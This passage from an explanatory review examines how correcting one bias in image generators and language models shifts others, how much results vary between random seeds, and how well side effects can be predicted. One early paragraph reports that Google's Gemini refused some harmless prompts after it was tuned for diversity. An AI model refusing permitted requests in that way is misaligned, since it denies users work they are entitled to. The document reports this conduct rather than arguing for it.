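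In February 2024, Google paused the generation of pictures of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users had complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to draw white people.

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's own explanation. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not produce people of only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range, such as those that name an ethnicity or a historical setting. Separately, the model became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

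Gemini's failure involved different prompts rather than different bias axes. A varied set of people may be a sensible target for "football players", but the setting largely determines who should appear for German soldiers in 1943, so the same correction produces a new error. The tuning would have passed a test that used only open-ended prompts. Raghavan gives no figures for how often the tuning failed or how much it improved results for ordinary prompts.

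### Side effects in language models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for side effects of bias correction in ten language models. They applied four correction methods to each model and targeted gender, race, religion and profession in turn, which gave 160 experiments. After each correction, they also tested for bias in the three untargeted categories.

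They used StereoSet, a collection of short contexts, each with a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an irrelevant one. Two percentages feed into the main score. SS is how often the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, with 50% as the ideal. LMS is how often it prefers at least one of those two to the irrelevant sentence, which measures basic competence. The combined score is:

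ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The correction significantly improved this score on the targeted axis in only 20.6% of experiments. It significantly worsened the score in 31.5% of the tests on other axes.

A lower ICAT score doesn't always mean more bias. Suppose a correction reduces SS from 60 to 55 but also reduces LMS from 90 to 78. The model is less biased, but its ICAT score falls from 72 to about 70 because its language modeling got worse. LMS fell in seven of the ten models, so some of the apparent side effects on bias were probably due to a general loss of language modeling ability. The religion category had only 78 test items, so one changed answer moves its SS by 1.3 points.

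The conclusion is also limited because many of these corrections failed to reduce the bias they targeted. The results are therefore better evidence about crude corrections than about a necessary trade-off. BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's parameters, did best, reducing the targeted SS in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 35% for the least successful method.

That method, called logit steering, finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates, say, "he" from "she", and removes it:

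h_new = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the list of numbers for a piece of text, and v is the gender direction, scaled to a length of 1. If the profession direction overlaps with v, removing v also removes some information about professions. For example, if the cosine between the two directions is 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), removing v takes away 36% of a signal along the profession direction. Chand and colleagues think this kind of overlap explains the side effects, but their experiments don't test that directly.

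A more successful correction also had side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, gave three language models preference training on questions about gender and then tested them on other attributes. The questions came from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Half of them don't give enough information to pick out a person, so the right answer is a neutral option such as "Unknown". The other half make clear which person is the right answer.

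Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, but on the questions without enough information, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three. Llama 3.1 8B also got worse on sexual orientation and disability on these questions. These losses didn't show in the overall figures because the gains on the clear questions were larger.

More errors on these questions don't necessarily mean more prejudice, because the accuracy measure counts any answer that names a person as wrong, even if it goes against the stereotype. The training also rewarded the models for naming a person when the text was clear, which may have made them more likely to name one when it was unclear. Some of the overall gains had little to do with bias. Mistral 7B often failed to give a valid answer before training, and it became better at following the required format.

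Side effects seem common in classifiers outside the shortcut experiments. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues, in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in up to 88.3% of scenarios.

### Correcting several axes together

The simplest way to avoid the mixing problem is to balance combinations instead of single axes. In the first example, a generator that drew equal numbers of men and women within each ethnic group would have an even split on both axes. InterMit's prompt rewriting does this for the axes it has already corrected. If it corrects setting and then clothing for nurses, it uses four prompts in equal numbers, one for each combination of indoor or outdoor setting and formal or informal clothes.

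Other recent methods change the generator itself, and their results suggest that corrections for several kinds of bias can coexist. *LightFair* (2025) trains separate add-on modules for gender and race, then loads both into Stable Diffusion. It tests them on all six combinations of two genders and three racial groups, and reports that they work well together without further training.

*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) trains a single correction for gender, race and age. The correction lowered the bias score from 0.45 to 0.05 on basic prompts and from 0.46 to 0.08 on more complex ones. The paper also measures how much the rest of the picture changes, because a correction could alter backgrounds or clothes without affecting any demographic count. The joint correction preserved these details better than earlier methods that targeted only one bias.

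*EquiSteer* can steer gender, race, age and body type at once. Its gender results show how large a correction is sometimes necessary. SDXL's pictures of CEOs were 44 percentage points from an even gender split before the correction and about one point after it. For librarians, the distance fell from 20 points to almost zero in SDXL, and from 50 to zero in a second generator, whose uncorrected pictures all showed the same gender.

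A model can do well on each axis separately and still leave out some combinations, as when older women nearly disappeared under two biases acting together. A correction tuned at one guidance scale may also weaken at another, a problem StayFair addresses for gender.

Balancing every combination isn't practical, since BiasConnect's eight axes alone give 6,912 of them. Developers therefore have to choose which axes to balance together, and correcting those can still shift the others.

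## Can the combined effect of many biases be predicted?

Researchers can predict only part of the combined effect. A skew in the data carries over to a model in a fairly regular way, and the effect of guidance is also fairly regular. Predictions of how correcting one bias will affect another are only moderately accurate, and they cover one correction at a time.

In *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrara (2023) argues that small biases can interact and compound into large unfairness that nobody foresaw. The term "butterfly effect" comes from the work of the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who found in the early 1960s that tiny changes to a weather model's starting conditions could lead to very different forecasts.

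### Six proposed causes

Ferrara ran no experiments for the paper, which lists six causes and cites other work for each.

| Cause | How it could magnify a bias | Support cited |
|---|---|---|
| Many input features | Adding or removing one feature changes a model's decisions | A law review article |
| Non-linear models | Errors grow as they pass through the model | A textbook on deep learning |
| Feedback loops | Biased outputs become new training data | A study of predictive policing |
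| Several components | Each component adds a bias, and the biases compound | A 2019 paper missing from the reference list |
| Stalled training or shifting data | The model settles on a poor solution, or meets data unlike its training data | Papers on changing data and on differences between training runs |
| Deliberate attacks | Small changes to the input produce biased results | Experiments showing that some groups are easier to attack |

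The evidence is strongest for attacks and feedback loops. Taori and Hashimoto's experiments also showed that a loop can magnify a bias, though fresh human data limit the growth. The arguments about input features, non-linearity and compounding are closer to analogy. They give reasons why a complex system could behave like Lorenz's weather model, but they don't show that small biases have grown in this way in practice. The compounding argument is the most relevant to how several biases combine, but it has the weakest support.

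Ferrara also gives real examples of harm. A healthcare algorithm used past costs to estimate medical need, and so gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. A recruiting tool trained on ten years of mostly male applications learned to prefer men. Neither example shows a butterfly effect, because nobody changed the initial bias slightly and measured what happened. The skew in the recruiting data was also not small. Ferrara adds that larger initial biases might have milder consequences, which makes the claim compatible with almost any result.

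### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

The word "unpredictable" can mean four different things here, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive to tiny changes | Nearly identical starting points lead to very different biases |
| Non-linear | Doubling a skew in the data doesn't double it in the outputs |
| Random between runs | Retraining on the same data gives a different bias |
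| Unmeasured | Predictions improve once someone measures the interaction or uses a better test |

Repeatedly replacing a share x with 4x(1 − x) shows how a tiny change in the starting share can greatly change the result. After ten steps, a starting share of 30% becomes 4%, while 30.1% becomes 62%. By contrast, in the feedback loop where each model multiplies the odds of a man by 1.5, starting shares of 60% and 60.1% both become 98.9% after ten models. That loop greatly amplifies the skew, but a small error in measuring the starting share barely changes the result.

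Amplification can still be sensitive to small differences in the starting share near a tipping point. If every step squared the odds, a starting share of 49% would fall below 1% after seven steps, and one of 51% would rise above 99%. Only shares close to an even split are this sensitive, and researchers can work out where the tipping point is.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small changes early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge, although this sensitivity faded quickly as training continued. The researchers compared the networks' parameters and internal activity, not their social biases, and two networks with different parameters can still draw women equally often.

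A non-linear effect can be easy to predict if it follows a smooth curve. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones, and tested it mostly with prompts designed to produce unsafe pictures.

| Unsafe pictures in training data | Unsafe pictures in outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
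| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The first 1.2 percentage points of unsafe data added about four points to the unsafe share of outputs, while the last 4.6 points added less than one. A curve that levels off fitted the study's seven main models well (R-squared 0.94), though seven data points are few for testing a curve.

The total increase in unsafe outputs was easier to predict than each category's share of it. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in the 1.2% dataset but accounted for only about a fifth of the increase. The study didn't measure demographic skew, so it shows only that a generator's output can change smoothly with the make-up of its data.

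### Same data, different seed

A random seed is a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how much the seed affects bias. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, five times with different seeds. They then adapted each version 20 times to each of two tasks, giving 100 models per task.

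To measure bias, they correlated each model's association between gender and occupation with the share of women in that occupation in the United States.

| Task | Performance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether two sentences mean the same | 0.87–0.90 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.960–0.965 | 0.26–0.51 |

The models were almost equally good at their tasks but differed widely in bias. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different models fit the training data about equally well, and which one training produces depends partly on chance.

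Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the idea in *The MultiBERTs* with 25 versions of a smaller BERT. Accuracy on a pronoun task was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, while the same kind of bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Part of that spread came from the classifiers they trained on top of BERT.

Even so, they could predict the average effect of a correction. When they trained each version further on text with randomly swapped pronouns, the average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The corrected versions ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping the original range. Someone who compared one original model with a corrected version of another could therefore conclude that the correction had made bias worse.

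Newer work suggests that some of the variation between seeds comes from unreliable measurements. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 training runs of small language models and found that training was largely consistent but bias scores varied a lot. They attributed this variation to small or poorly written bias tests, but didn't check that explanation.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of those models, each with 410 million parameters, on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the likelihoods a model assigns to two sentences. The overall preference for stereotypes varied by 3.94 percentage points between seeds, while the preference for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points.

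The number of questions could explain that difference. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 questions, but only 72 are about physical appearance. If a model chose the stereotype 60% of the time, independently on every question, the scores from ten runs would typically span 3.7 percentage points on the full test and 18 on the 72 appearance questions. The results therefore don't show that bias about appearance is less stable than other biases.

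Chance may also explain why mixing datasets seems to have an erratic effect. Yahia and colleagues used the StereoSet test to compare models trained on different mixtures of two text collections. As the share of one collection rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, the preference for stereotypes was 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%. The standard deviation between seeds on this test was 0.84 points, so a gap of one or two points between two models could easily be chance. This standard deviation comes from smaller models, so the comparison is rough.

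Better tests may not remove all of the variation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six versions of a speech model that differed only in their random seed. For Black speakers, the ethnic group on which the model performed worst, the spread of results was 2.7 times as wide as expected from a single run's uncertainty interval.

The available evidence points to more stability in image generators. When Friedrich and colleagues retrained three of their models with a second seed, the share of unsafe pictures changed by no more than 0.4 points. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained diffusion models on two separate sets of 30,000 small pictures of faces. Given the same starting noise, the models produced similar faces, even when their network designs differed. The faces were much less similar when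 the researchers deliberately gave the two sets different overall statistics.

*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) found similar agreement between seven kinds of diffusion model. But in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), two models trained on separate halves of a set of celebrity faces diverged when they started from pictures with only a little noise. These comparisons measure how alike the pictures are. Two models that turn the same noise into the same faces must show women equally often, but pictures that are only similar could still differ in perceived gender or age. Counting how often each group appears across several seeds of a large text-to-image model would test this directly.

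### What a correlation of 0.65 leaves unexplained

A word's gender skew in LAION-400M predicts its skew in Stable Diffusion fairly well, and stronger guidance usually raises men's share in male-majority occupations. The side effects of correcting a bias are also partly predictable. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* compared the side effects predicted by its tool, BiasConnect, with those of real corrections to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found an average correlation of 0.65 across 26 occupations.

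The square of 0.65 is 0.42, so a straight line based on the predictions would explain 42% of the variance in the real side effects and leave 58% unexplained. The typical error would be:

√(1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.76

This is 76% of the error from ignoring the predictions and always guessing the average side effect.

Developers would find it more useful to know how many harmful side effects the predictions would catch. In the study, 29.4% of the side effects were harmful. Suppose BiasConnect predicted harm equally often, and the predicted and measured scores both followed a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.65, it would catch about 60% of the harmful side effects, and about 40% of its warnings would be false alarms. Random warnings at the same rate would catch 29%.

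Even a correlation of 0.65 may overstate how well BiasConnect predicts. The predicted and observed scores are both measured from the bias before correction, so they would be correlated even if the predictions were useless. The correlation would be 0.5 if the bias before correction and the predicted and observed biases after it all varied independently and by equal amounts. A better test would compare the predicted and observed biases after correction, controlling for the bias before it.

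Accuracy also depends on the occupation. The correlation was 0.91 for musicians and 0.82 for lawyers, so it must have been below the average for some others. The correlation rose to 0.95 when the researchers corrected biases by changing prompts, but BiasConnect makes its predictions from nearly the same prompts.

### Too many combinations to test

Eight bias axes have 28 pairs and 56 triples. Each pair needs testing in both directions, since changing one bias can affect the other without the reverse being true. If every axis has only two values, the axes define 2⁸, or 256, groups. If all 256 were equally common, estimating each group's share with a standard error of one tenth of that share would take 25,500 pictures per prompt.

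Each of BiasConnect's axes has two to six values, which makes the numbers larger. The table shows how many prompts it would take to name every value or combination of values, and how many pictures that requires at 48 per prompt.

| Attributes named in each prompt | Prompts | Pictures for one occupation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26 | 1,248 |
| Two | 289 | 13,872 |
| Three | 1,796 | 86,208 |
| All eight | 6,912 | 331,776 |

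For 26 occupations, the bottom row comes to 8.6 million pictures. Testing five guidance scales and four wordings would multiply that by 20. The wording matters because rephrasing the same request can reverse a skew.

These numbers are why many interactions remain unmeasured, but they aren't evidence that the interactions are large or erratic. In Rahul and colleagues' audit of language models, only 3.0% of identity pairs interacted. If most interactions are negligible, a small set of well-chosen tests could find most of the important ones.

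### What an auditor can still do

An auditor can start with attributes that often occur together in the training data or in the model's existing outputs, and with combinations where an error would do the most harm. Changing one attribute at a time, as BiasConnect does, takes only 26 extra prompts per occupation and can help the auditor choose which pairs to test more thoroughly. This method can miss an interaction that appears only when two attributes change together.

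Statistical design can reduce the work further when the test describes a person and measures how a model treats them. With eight two-valued attributes, a standard design needs 64 of the 256 possible descriptions to estimate all eight separate effects and all 28 pairwise interactions. The design assumes that interactions between three or more attributes are negligible. It doesn't help when the test counts which kinds of people a generator draws by default.

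Any change to the data, guidance scale or model can shift bias along several axes, so an auditor should repeat the same tests after each change, including tests of axes it wasn't meant to affect. Comparing the results with a prediction written beforehand would show whether the auditor's method can forecast side effects or only explain them afterwards.

An auditor of a finished model doesn't need to retrain it, since users will only use that version, but a developer who claims that a training method reduces bias needs several training runs. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), cognitive bias scores varied between three random seeds, but the scores averaged across seeds correlated strongly with those of the fully fine-tuned model.

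Training more models doesn't make up for testing them on few examples. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of training on swapped pronouns, with 25 models for each. The difference in bias looked significant when they allowed only for variation between random seeds (p = 0.005), but not when they also allowed for having tested only 60 occupations (p = 0.132).
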